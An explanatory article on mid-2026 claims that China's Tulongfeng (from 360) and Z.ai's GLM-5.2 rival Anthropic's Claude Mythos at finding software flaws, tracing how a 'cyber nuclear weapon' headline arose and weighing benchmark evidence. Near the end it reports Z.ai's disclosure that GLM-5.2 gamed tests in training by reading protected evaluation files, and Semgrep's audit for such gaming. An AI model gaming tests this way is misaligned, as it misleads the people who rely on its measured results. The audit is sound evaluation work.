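# The Chinese AI systems said in mid-2026 to rival Claude Mythos at finding software flaws

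## What was announced, by whom, and how the headline arose

Claude Mythos is a line of AI models from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic lets only selected organisations use the models because they are unusually good at finding software flaws and building attacks that exploit them. In June 2026 two Chinese systems drew comparisons with Mythos. GLM-5.2 is a general-purpose language model from Z.ai, and Tulongfeng is a flaw-finding tool from the cybersecurity company 360 Security Technology, whose founder, Zhou Hongyi, presented it as "China's version of Mythos".

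Companies made both systems, and the coverage names no Chinese government body as having released either. Both announcements came in June. By early July, some news stories had merged them into a single, mostly wrong claim that China had released an AI model that rivals Mythos and had called it a "cyber nuclear weapon". Zhou had used that phrase in his speech for Mythos, the American model. The evidence on whether the Chinese systems rival Mythos is mixed.

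The main dates, all in 2026, are these:

- April 7: Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Mythos Preview, the first model of the line, together with a programme that gives selected organisations access to it for defence.
- June 9: Anthropic launched two successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.
- June 13: Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service.
- June 16: Z.ai published the model's weights, the trained parameters that anyone can then download and run. The blogger Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, gives both of the GLM-5.2 dates.
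- June 24: Zhou unveiled Tulongfeng and a companion defence tool, Yitianzhen, at the ISC.AI 2026 conference in Beijing. The Straits Times' *China’s 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic’s Mythos* carried Reuters' account.
- June 26: The Wall Street Journal reported that security researchers saw GLM-5.2 as a match for Mythos at finding flaws. The date comes from Expert Insights' *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos*, and NDTV relayed the substance.
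- June 30: Tech.co's *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* (2026) told its readers that China had "finally caught up".

### Flaws, exploits and open weights

Most of the dispute involves a few terms, which can be explained using a hotel with electronic door locks. Suppose that every lock of one brand opens without a card for a second or two after a power cut. This is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the system should forbid. It exists whether or not anyone has noticed it. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the lock's maker does not know of it or has not yet fixed it. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to repair it.

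An exploit is code that makes use of a vulnerability. In the hotel, it would be a gadget that cuts the power to one door and turns the handle in time. Someone can find a vulnerability without ever managing to build an exploit for it.

A system could match Mythos at finding software flaws and still be far worse at exploiting them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's own researchers (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write working exploits for flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. A headline that says "rivals Mythos" could refer to either finding flaws or exploiting them.

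All these systems can work as agents. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and choosing each step based on earlier results. The harness is the software around the model that chooses what the model sees and guides it through the task. A good harness can make up for some weakness in the model, and 360 says it has built roughly this kind of harness.

Anthropic keeps its model's weights private and sells access to the model, so it can log every request and refuse customers it distrusts. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights, which means that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that a company running its own model can detect and ban an abusive user, but nobody can do this when people run a model on their own computers.

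### Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In April, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Its examples included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the flaw.

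The maintainers of both programs had fixed those flaws by the time of the announcement. Outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for most of the total. Carlini and colleagues reported that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities found so far, so the team withheld the details of the rest. For some of these it published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let the company prove later that it already had the findings in April. Human experts had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases.

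The same team wrote that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack, and that the abilities followed from general progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, a Chinese laboratory that sets out only to build a better coding model may also get one that is better at finding flaws.

Anthropic said it held the model back because it did not yet have safeguards (training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests) strong enough to block the most dangerous outputs, and because it wanted defenders to get to work before models of similar ability became widely available. It therefore set up Project Glasswing, which gave access to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, announced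 the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It also forecast that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. A Chinese rival in late June would have arrived about five months before the early end of that range.

The April announcement also listed China among the states behind serious cyberattacks and argued that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. This gave Chinese security executives some grounds to conclude that the programme was not meant for them.

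Mythos 5 and Fable 5 followed on June 9. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When someone using Fable 5 asks about cybersecurity, separate AI systems that screen for misuse pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 does not have those cyber safeguards, and at launch Anthropic offered it only to Glasswing partners. Reuters described the model at the centre of that month's US export restrictions as a less powerful version of Mythos, and Zhou called Fable 5 a "neutered" one. Those descriptions can mislead, because Fable 5 is much weaker at hacking in practice but about as strong at nearly everything else.

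Anthropic rated Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases, at less than half the price. It therefore matters little which of the two a news story means by "Mythos". Confusing either with Fable 5 is a more serious mistake, because equaling Fable 5 on a public coding leaderboard is not evidence of a system's ability to attack software. Both June models went offline under a US export-control directive, but Anthropic has since restored them.

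### The two Chinese companies

360, also known as Qihoo 360, was founded in 2005. It grew through antivirus software and later moved into security for businesses and government. South China Morning Post's *Qihoo 360, China’s biggest cybersecurity firm, wants to become China’s cyberwarfare defender* describes its ambitions in national cyber defence, which go back to at least 2019. Zhou sits on China's top political advisory body. Since 2020, the company has been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign firms subject to trade restrictions, over alleged links to the Chinese military. Page (2026), in *Sanctioned Chinese cyber giant claims AI can rival Anthropic’s Mythos*, reports that in June 2026 the Pentagon described 360 as part of China's defence industrial base, with ties to the country's intelligence services. The company denies the allegations.

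SecurityWeek had reported in April on 360's claims to find flaws with AI, after Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich who studies Chinese cybersecurity, analysed them. In June, 360 added the Tulongfeng name and the explicit comparison with Mythos. Tulongfeng and Yitianzhen are named after the dragon-slaying sabre and heavenly sword in a classic martial arts novel. Neither is a new language model. Zhou said Chinese models were 20 to 30 per cent behind American ones in basic ability, and he sought to compensate by combining existing models with security expertise, databases of known flaws and automated tools. He also announced a counterpart to Glasswing. Chinese technology firms and operators of critical infrastructure will get the tools first, according to Caijing's *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全行业* (2026), which carries 360's press text labelled as company publicity.

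Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, by contrast builds general AI models. It was founded in 2019, according to CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US government. Its founder, Jie Tang, is a professor at Tsinghua University. GLM-5.2 is a very large model, with 753 billion parameters by Willison's account, and accepts only text as input. Z.ai published it under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Most hosting services charged $4.40 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output, compared with $25 for Anthropic's recent Opus models.

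Z.ai did not market GLM-5.2 as a security tool. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) lists three capability claims in the launch statement, none of them about cybersecurity: it was the company's most capable open model, it could handle a million tokens of text at once, and it led on long tasks done without supervision. The South China Morning Post noted that the launch came shortly after Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Z.ai used the statement to argue that a small group should not be able to revoke access to frontier AI.

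### How the phrase travelled

Zhou spoke in Chinese and used the phrase 网络核武器, literally "network nuclear weapon". In the press text that Caijing carried, he used it to explain why Mythos had caused such a shock. Zhou argued that Mythos can find flaws on its own, analyse them and even construct the means of attack, which makes it the AI era's equivalent of a cyber nuclear weapon and a new strategic deterrent. The same text says only that Tulongfeng's capability equals that of Mythos. Beijing News' *周鸿祎不再做“安全龙虾”了，要做中国版Mythos* (2026) included the same sentence about Mythos a day later.

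At first, reports in English agreed that Zhou Hongyi had applied the phrase to Anthropic's model. Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a “Chinese Mythos”* (2026) and Shen's *Mutually assured disruption?* (2026), for the South China Morning Post, both said so. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* worked from a machine translation of the Chinese transcript and quoted the phrase as a description of what Mythos can do. None of these accounts says that Zhou used the phrase for his own tool.

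Zhou came close by implication, though, because if Mythos is a cyber nuclear weapon and Tulongfeng is its equal, then Tulongfeng is one too. According to Shen, he even encouraged that reading when he said that a domestic Mythos would give China a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability", much as nuclear-armed states deter one another. A reporter who wrote that Zhou had called both systems cyber nuclear weapons was making a reasonable inference from the speech, but the inference was then wrongly presented as a quotation.

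On June 26, The News International's *New AI weapon?* described Zhou as calling both Mythos and Tulongfeng "cyber nuclear weapons". Red Hot Cyber's *China responds to the Anthropic Mythos* (2026), published the same day, applied the phrase only to Mythos but wrongly linked it to the restrictions on access to the model. 360's press text ties the phrase to the model's capabilities. Zhou also complained at length about access, but separately.

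TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils "China's version of Mythos"* calls 360's two tools "two AI models", which makes them sound like the same kind of thing as GLM-5.2. The headline of The Verge's *China's Z.ai claims it can match Mythos on cybersecurity* attributes the claim to the company, but the article's first sentence attributes it to "some researchers". The headline is also hard to reconcile with an estimate by Z.ai's founder, Tang, reported by The Decoder, that a Chinese model of the Mythos class would arrive before the first quarter of 2027. That estimate suggests he did not believe Z.ai had just released one.

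Tech.co's June 30 story covers only GLM-5.2. It does not mention 360 or use the nuclear phrase. Tech.co wrote "China" where it meant a Chinese company, and added that the US government was concerned, without naming an official who had said so.

A Turkish-language story published in Kıbrıs Manşet at about the same time fully merges the accounts of Z.ai and 360. It opens by saying that a Chinese AI company, which it identifies as Z.ai, claims to have developed a "cyber nuclear weapon". Several paragraphs later, it contradicts this by correctly reporting that Zhou of 360 had used those words to describe Mythos.

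The July date arose because the coverage continued. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, published on July 1, presented the match with Mythos as new and placed the open-weight release on June 13, when only subscribers got the model. Z.ai did not make a strong cybersecurity claim of its own until August, and that claim was about a later model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing that model's weights by two weeks because it was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws.

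### Three claims about two systems

The first of three claims to assess is Zhou's, that Tulongfeng equals Mythos. As evidence, he said it had found 3,432 flaws, 105 of them confirmed by Chinese authorities. Reuters could not verify the figures, and Page found that 360 had published no technical evidence for them.

Security researchers made the second, narrower claim that GLM-5.2 matches Mythos at finding flaws, though it trails the leading American models at much else. Reports differ on how much the researchers were claiming. Axios wrote that tests by two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, put GLM-5.2 on a par with "leading U.S. models", which may not include Mythos.

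The US government's testers rated GLM-5.2 less favorably. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on July 8 and published it on July 17. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight system at the time of its release, but put its cyber capabilities at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, which managed two Firefox exploits compared with Mythos Preview's 181. The researchers and CAISI could both be right, since the researchers were talking about finding flaws and CAISI about cyber ability more broadly.

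## 360's case that its tool equals Mythos

Zhou Hongyi conceded that Chinese models trail the best American ones by 20 to 30 per cent, but argued that a weaker model can do the same job as a stronger one if a company organises the work around it well enough. The launch reports do not explain how he measured the gap, so the figure is probably best treated as a rough estimate.

He also argued that China should not just wait for better models. In his account, attackers and defenders stayed in rough balance for 30 years because serious flaws were hard to find, and only a few top experts and state teams could keep finding them. AI makes the search quick and cheap. If only American organisations have the best AI, they can find weaknesses in the software China runs on while Chinese defenders remain unaware of them. Zhou calls this "one-way transparency". According to 雷峰网's *360发布“中国版Mythos”图龙锋*,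 a Chinese report on the launch, he described it as the second such threat, after the foreign hacking groups that hid in Chinese systems and that 360 spent 20 years dealing with. A tool that finds flaws well may still not deter attacks.

### A team against a genius

In the speech, as The Straits Times quotes it, Zhou compared the American approach to training a "genius hacker" and 360's to organising a professional team. The genius stands for a single very strong model, and the team for a group of agents that divide the work.

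In *让Agent挖漏洞*, the journalist 李 (2026) gives illustrative numbers for the argument. A model that would score 80 points on its own may perform at 90 inside a good harness. If 100 points stands for the best American model, which fits the lower end of Zhou's estimate, the harness makes up only half of the difference.

360 points to its data. 李 cites 250,000 vulnerabilities that the company has reported to regulators, 38 billion samples of attacks from around the world and more than 6 billion samples of malicious software. 360 used some of this data to train a specialised security model, which is one component of the system, and built some of it into the agents. Competitors would probably find the data harder to copy than the harness.

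The company's human expertise is less secure. According to War on the Rocks' *From World Champions to State Assets*, 360's Vulcan team was by 2020 by far the largest Chinese contributor to Microsoft's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Yuki Chen, who made nearly 70 per cent of the team's submissions, left that year with other members to start a rival company. Zhou says Tulongfeng turns the experience of individual experts into a repeatable process, so that finding flaws becomes more like factory production than winning a lottery. If that works, 360 now depends less on people like Chen.

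Some of the best evidence for the team approach comes from Cloudflare, an American internet infrastructure company that had access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. It tried the model on more than 50 of its own code repositories. Its engineers found that a single agent told to look for flaws in a large body of code covered very little of it. Many agents with narrow tasks did better, and adding a second agent to dispute the first one's findings removed a lot of false alarms. Other leading general-purpose models found many of the same underlying flaws when the engineers ran them in the same harness.

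The other models would identify an interesting flaw and explain clearly why it mattered, but stop without establishing whether an attacker could use it. Mythos Preview could go on to prove whether a flaw was exploitable, and could combine several minor flaws into one serious attack. Cloudflare's experience therefore supports Zhou on finding flaws but counts against him on exploiting them.

It also shows a weakness in his comparison, because Cloudflare had built a team of agents using Mythos itself. If a harness adds ten points to a weaker model, it may well improve a stronger one too, which would leave some of the gap in place.

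360's researchers made more modest claims than their founder. 财经网's *360发布AI安全报告* (2026), company publicity from the day before the launch, summarises a report in which they distinguish a "model" route from an "engineering" route and decline to call either right. They wrote that strong models are more general and cover more ground, while agents built by security experts go deeper and stay closer to real attacks and defence.

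Zhou, by contrast, said that only 360 had made the agent approach work, which is doubtful. Cyber Security 360's *Anche la Cina sviluppa l'AI per la cyber*, from an Italian trade publication, places Tulongfeng in an established line of research. Google's Project Naptime had already shown that models find flaws better when they have specialised tools and can check their guesses automatically. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a competition for systems that find and repair flaws in real software. These precedents make 360's design more believable but less original.

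### What the two tools do

360 has described only in outline how Tulongfeng works. According to CBINEWS's *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026), its agents first model the likely threats to a piece of software and identify the parts most exposed to attack. They then trace how data moves through the code to find possible flaws, and test each one in an isolated environment to confirm whether it is real. The agents then review their own work, which the company says improves them over time.

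Yitianzhen is a defensive tool that plans tasks on a live network, judges which security alerts matter and coordinates the response, work that now occupies many human analysts. Zhou said it would be needed even if Tulongfeng succeeds, because nobody can find every flaw. The figures he gave at the launch concern Tulongfeng, so there is little besides the description on which to assess Yitianzhen.

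Reports of the launch differ on how much Zhou claimed for Tulongfeng. CBINEWS wrote that it equals Mythos in finding flaws and surpasses it in some unspecified respects. 雷峰网 reported more broadly that Tulongfeng has the same capability as Mythos. The narrower claim about finding flaws is much easier to defend, because the clearest measured advantage of Mythos Preview over earlier models was in building exploits. Tulongfeng also writes exploit code as part of its testing, according to CBINEWS, but 360 gave no success rate for that at the launch.

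### 3,432 found, 105 confirmed

Zhou's main evidence was the pair of numbers from the launch. The confirmed flaws come to about 3 per cent of the total.

If 360 counted honestly, the larger number shows that the system produces many findings, but it is weak evidence of their quality. A trivial flaw in an obscure program adds as much to the total as a critical flaw in Windows, and so does a false alarm that nobody has caught. The smaller number is better evidence because somebody outside the company looked at the findings, but it doesn't show how serious the flaws were. CBINEWS wrote that regulators had confirmed all 105 as high-risk. 雷峰网 wrote only that the national vulnerability database had rated several of the flaws as high-risk, which is the safer version because other launch reports use the same wording.

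The other 97 per cent could still be real. Someone has to read each report, reproduce the problem and decide whether it is new, and AI systems now produce reports faster than people can do this. Anthropic was in a similar position in April, when maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. 360 also says that Tulongfeng tested its findings before anyone else saw them.

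The ratio also depends on how many of the 3,432 findings 360 had submitted for confirmation, which the launch reports don't give. The 105 confirmations would show that the tool is very accurate if 360 had submitted 110 findings, but would be a poor result if it had submitted all 3,432 a year earlier.

Experience with other systems suggests that a fair number of unreviewed findings will be wrong. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks saw a false positive rate of about 30 per cent when it used Mythos and two other American models on its products, though the rate fell as the company taught the model about the software it was searching. There is no particular reason to think 360's rate is the same, and it could be much higher or lower, but a 30 per cent rate would leave about 2,400 real flaws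 in 360's total. Cisco, the network equipment maker, wrote that leading models in general make wrong claims so often that their output is "worthless" without review.

A few specific findings are more informative than 360's total. 财经网 reports that 360's agents found 13 zero-days in Flowise, a platform for building AI applications. Flowise's developers, who know the code best, confirmed 12 of them and had fixed five by late June. The same system found 23 flaws in OpenClaw, a popular framework for running AI agents, and ten products derived from it. 360 rated 12 of these as high-severity or worse. However, 360 chose which examples to publicise, and fast-growing AI tools are probably easier targets than a mature operating system such as OpenBSD, where Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw.

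The makers of older and more heavily examined software have confirmed more flaws from Mythos than Chinese authorities had from Tulongfeng. LWN's *Firefox* reports the announcement that version 150 of the browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by Mythos Preview. That is more than two and a half times the number confirmed in all the software Tulongfeng had examined. But Axios reports that the lead developer of Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, got one minor bug from Mythos, another issue that he judged insignificant, and several false alarms.

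### The old flaws in Microsoft's software

Zhou also cited three discoveries: a five-year-old flaw in the core of Windows, an eight-year-old one in Office and a ten-year-old one in Excel. According to CBINEWS, he said Microsoft had officially recognised all three.

Finding such flaws is more impressive than finding a large number of flaws. Security researchers have searched Microsoft's products for decades and can earn money for what they find, so a serious flaw that survives for eight years is one that many capable people have missed. Age is only a rough guide to difficulty, though, because a flaw may also survive in code that few people examine.

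The evidence for the Windows flaw is the weakest. In April, SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reported that 360 had claimed to have found a Windows kernel flaw, CVE-2026-24293, and that Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with the discovery. This appears to be the same five-year-old flaw that Zhou mentioned in June. 360 may have found it independently, but after the credited researchers.

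The Office flaw, CVE-2026-32190, is a stronger example. 360 says its agent found it within minutes, and TechBullion reports 360's claim that Microsoft's security response centre acknowledged the discovery. An acknowledgment would show that 360 reported a real flaw in an important product, but not how much of the work the AI did, because Microsoft thanks whoever sends in a report and does not usually investigate how they found the problem.

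### An outside assessment from April

Eugenio Benincasa, the ETH Zurich researcher whose analysis SecurityWeek covered, published the most detailed outside assessment of 360's system two months before it was named Tulongfeng. He had read a series of the company's announcements in Chinese, and his assessment appeared on Natto Thoughts, a research blog about Chinese cybersecurity. At that point 360 claimed to have found close to 1,000 vulnerabilities, more than 50 of them high-severity.

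Benincasa thought the claims pointed to a significant ability to find flaws, possibly similar in scale to Mythos's, but he did not think the system matched the reasoning that Anthropic had described. He thought it was closer to Google's Big Sleep, an AI system that speeds up particular stages of a researcher's work but does not do the whole job by itself. 360's account of the Tianfu Cup, a major Chinese hacking contest, fits this reading. The company won the contest and said its AI had contributed to about half of the flaws it identified there, so people presumably found the other half without it.

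But he also said, in a Bloomberg story carried by Insurance Journal (2026), that even if 360 had overstated some of its claims, the underlying abilities were maturing and AI was becoming "something closer to a scalable engine for vulnerability research".

Benincasa made this assessment by comparing the two companies' announcements, without testing either system, and 360 has had time to improve its tool since April. In June, 360 described agents that do everything from choosing a target to confirming the flaw, which would go beyond Big Sleep as he characterised it. An outside test would need to establish whether the tool really works that way without much human help.

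No such test existed at the launch. The Decoder pointed out that 360 had offered nothing like the independent tests and benchmarks available for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Outsiders could not easily run their own tests, either. *360公司推出针对Claude Mythos的回应性产品,引发在华企业非对称AI风险* (Chen, Zhao and Yu, 2026), an analysis for the research company Gartner, noted that 360 had opened the tool only to its domestic alliance partners.

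Anthropic's early claims for Mythos were also hard to check. SecurityWeek noted in April that Anthropic had been credited with only a few dozen publicly catalogued flaws. The difference is that several organisations with access to Mythos Preview later published their findings, including disappointing ones. By June 11, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, had compiled the public evidence. Epoch AI also noted the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. If the sceptics are right, equalling Mythos on such benchmarks is less exclusive than Zhou's speech implied.

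### Test results since June

360 eventually got a benchmark result for Tulongfeng. On October 30, 中金在线's *刷新世界记录！360图龙锋以99.4%漏洞挖掘成功率登顶CyberGym* (2026), which reads like company publicity, reported that the tool had taken first place on CyberGym with a success rate of 99.4 per cent. The ranking also includes models and agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built CyberGym from 1,507 real flaws that developers had already fixed in 188 large software projects. According to GCSA, a security alliance that has entered its own agent, the main test gives the agent a description of a flaw and the code as it was before the repair. The agent must then write an input that triggers the flaw in the old version but not in the repaired one. A score of 99.4 per cent means that Tulongfeng failed on about nine of the 1,507 flaws.

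This is a demanding test of whether a system can understand a large body of code and prove that a problem exists. But the agent learns at the start what is wrong, so the test doesn't measure whether it can find unknown flaws. In the hotel example, the tester would already know that the locks open after a power cut and would only have to demonstrate it on a door. The headline in 中金在线 calls the result a success rate for discovering vulnerabilities, although the text correctly calls it a rate for reproducing them.

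Several other Chinese systems had come close by then. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа reported in *Китайското ИИ решение с отворен код е трето в света по сигурност* that the agent DoGNAVY reached third place in early August with 90.8 per cent. It used a single open model, while the systems ranked above it combined several closed ones. Two weeks later, China Science Daily reported that the security company Sangfor and a team at Fudan University held the top two places, with 93.1 and 91.2 per cent.

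DoGNAVY's result supports Zhou's argument by showing that good organisation can take an openly available model most of the way to the top of this ranking. It also makes Tulongfeng's score less distinctive. When many systems score above 90 per cent, a test no longer separates them well, and a high score may not carry over to other work. For example, SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* reports that Z.ai's later model GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym but did less well than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks.

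Tulongfeng was also the first system in China to pass an evaluation by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, according to *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026) in the telecommunications newspaper 人民邮电报. The evaluation has 12 requirements covering the variety of targets, the complexity of tasks, automation and accuracy. The last two address the doubts about human help and false alarms, so the pass is some evidence in the tool's favor. It shows that Tulongfeng met a Chinese standard, but Mythos has not taken the same test, so the two can't be compared on it.

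By November 4, the total had grown to more than 15,000 vulnerabilities, according to 徐 (2026) in *以AI技术赋能全球漏洞治理，360图龙锋入选世界互联网大会实践案例*. That implies more than 80 new findings a day since the launch, too many for a small team of experts to check carefully by hand, so the total presumably rests mostly on the system's own testing. 徐 gives no new number of confirmed flaws, but names some of the products in which Tulongfeng found vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and says that 360 has been pressing the makers to confirm and fix them. Anthropic can therefore check some of Tulongfeng's findings itself.

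## The case that GLM-5.2 matches Mythos at finding flaws

Outside researchers made the case for GLM-5.2, which makes it more credible than 360's claims for its own product. The Wall Street Journal made the boldest claim in its headline, "China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race", but the opening paragraph limited the match to "some cybersecurity scenarios". Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance* cites the Journal's story as saying that, with additional prompting, both GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 could match Mythos at finding bugs.

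Anthropic sells Opus 4.8 to the general public. If the researchers were right about both models, Mythos never had much of a lead at finding flaws, and Z.ai did not have to do anything extraordinary to catch up.

In *WSJ Article Claiming China Has Matched Anthropic Is Obvious Nonsense*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the headline false and the underlying result old. He argued that many models can identify a given flaw if someone provides enough resources and points them at the right code, whereas Mythos can find flaws by itself and at scale. A good test of the claim would therefore give a model a whole program to search on its own, and the main test behind the story comes fairly close to that.

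### Semgrep's test in June

Semgrep, a company that sells tools for finding flaws in code, published *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) on June 22. Its researchers measured how well models find one type of flaw, the insecure direct object reference (IDOR), which is a missing check on whether a user may see a particular record. On a website with an IDOR, a user can change the number in a request for their own account and get somebody else's.

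IDORs are common, and both AI models and older scanning tools have trouble finding them because the flaw is a missing check rather than a dangerous line of code. A model has to work out who should be allowed to see what, often across several files.

The researchers scored each model on three measures. Precision is the share of a model's reports that are real flaws, and recall is the share of the real flaws that the model reports. F1 combines them:

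F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a program has 40 real flaws, and a model makes ten reports, eight of them correct. Its precision is 80 per cent, its recall is 20 per cent and its F1 is 32 per cent. The simple average of precision and recall would be 50 per cent, but F1 stays closer to the lower number, so a model can't score well by making only one report that is almost certain to be correct.

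GLM-5.2 scored an F1 of 39 per cent, at a cost of about $0.17 per flaw found. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 37 per cent with Opus 4.6 and 28 per cent with the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The next-best open-weight model, MiniMax M3, scored 23 per cent. Semgrep's own harness scored 53 per cent with Opus 4.8 and 61 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

This was a surprisingly good result for a cheap model that anyone can download. GLM-5.2 was given a short explanation of IDORs and a suggested search strategy, but it had to search whole codebases itself, so Mowshowitz's complaint about pointing models at the right code only partly applies. CAISI also later judged that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 have similar cyber abilities, which is consistent with their near tie here.

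The June test did not include Mythos, despite its title. Cyber Security News nevertheless listed Claude Code's 32 to 37 per cent in a table column headed "Claude Mythos", so readers could easily conclude that GLM-5.2 had beaten Mythos. Semgrep warned that it had tested one type of flaw on one dataset in one run.

Graphistry, the other company whose results were in the news, tested GLM-5.2 on what Axios described as cybersecurity investigation. According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026), the model solved 28 of the 59 tasks in Graphistry's CyBT-CTF evaluation, the best result for an open-weight model and level with some setups built on closed ones. A Claude Opus model running in Graphistry's own harness, Louie.ai, solved 35. Axios also reported that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model Graphistry would recommend for a "frontier-like" experience.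 The result is decent evidence that GLM-5.2 is useful for security work in general, but little evidence of how well it finds unknown flaws, and eWeek gives no score for Mythos.

### What happened when Semgrep looked again

In June, the Claude models ran inside Claude Code while GLM-5.2 ran in a minimal harness. A month later, Semgrep's *Kimi K3's Code Security Results Look Competitive* (2026) tested every model with the same prompt and minimal harness. GLM-5.2's lead over Opus 4.8 shrank to 0.2 percentage points, with scores of 34.5 and 34.3 per cent. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 34.0.

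GLM-5.2 did better than Kimi K3 in two ways that these three scores don't show. About 86 per cent of its reports were correct, compared with 68 per cent of Kimi K3's. On the largest codebase, Kimi K3's F1 fell to roughly 6 per cent, while GLM-5.2 and the leading American models averaged around 20 per cent. GLM-5.2's result there supports the comparison with Mythos, because a model that did well only on small, tidy programs would not be much of a rival.

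There was also some reason to suspect cheating. Z.ai had disclosed that GLM-5.2 was more prone than its predecessor to gaming tests during training, for example by reading protected files that held the evaluation. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) checked for this. The researchers repaired the flaws that GLM-5.2 had reported, and on a second scan it no longer reported them. When they renamed the variables throughout the code, it still made most of the same reports. It also did not flag safe code that resembled an IDOR. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.2 and the other models were reasoning about the code and had not gamed the benchmark.

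The audit's other results were less flattering, although the researchers had deliberately picked the hardest of their four codebases, which had 27 known IDORs. They scanned it five times with each model. GLM-5.2 found about 14 per cent of the flaws in a typical scan, much the same as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The American models kept finding the same four flaws, while GLM-5.2's results varied more and included six different flaws over the five scans.

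This inconsistency can be an advantage for a cheap model, because users can afford to run it again. Drew Dennison, Semgrep's chief technology officer, said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that "a cheap model run 10 times can beat an expensive one run once." In the audit, five scans increased GLM-5.2's coverage by a little over half.

Between them, the models found 8 of the 27 flaws. They found the missing check in the file-download code, the standard example in tutorials, but missed the same mistake in the code that handles documents and prompts. If a test consists of a few easy flaws and many that no model can find, a fairly good model and a somewhat better one will get about the same score, so similar scores on such a test are weak evidence that two models are equally good.

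Semgrep also tried GLM-5.2 on a second type of flaw, server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into making requests on their behalf. Its coverage fell from 22 per cent to 5.6 per cent. Semgrep gave no comparable figure for the American models, which may have done just as badly.

### The test that included Mythos

By late August, customers could run Mythos in Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, so the researchers added it to their IDOR benchmark. They published the results on August 25 in Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026). They call the model "Mythos" without saying whether it was Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

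GLM-5.2 had higher precision than Mythos (82.6 per cent against 80.0) and higher recall (16.0 per cent against 13.9). Its F1 score was 26.8 per cent, against 23.7 for Mythos. Taken at face value, this is the best evidence for the Journal's claim, because it compares the two models on the same type of flaw in the same programs.

Human reviewers had confirmed 144 IDORs in the four codebases, and Mythos found 20 of them. A recall of 16.0 per cent would mean that GLM-5.2 found about 23. That is a lead of only three flaws, which could easily be luck.

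Even that lead may not exist, because Semgrep seems to have scored GLM-5.2 against a smaller set of flaws than it used for Mythos. Semgrep says a full run of GLM-5.2 cost $4.29, or $0.23 per real flaw found, which implies about 19 flaws. Getting 19 reports right out of 23 would give the 82.6 per cent precision that Semgrep published. But 19 is 16.0 per cent of 119, and only 13.2 per cent of 144. The published figures for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 also fit a total of 119. If Semgrep did use the smaller set for these models, Mythos found one more flaw than GLM-5.2.

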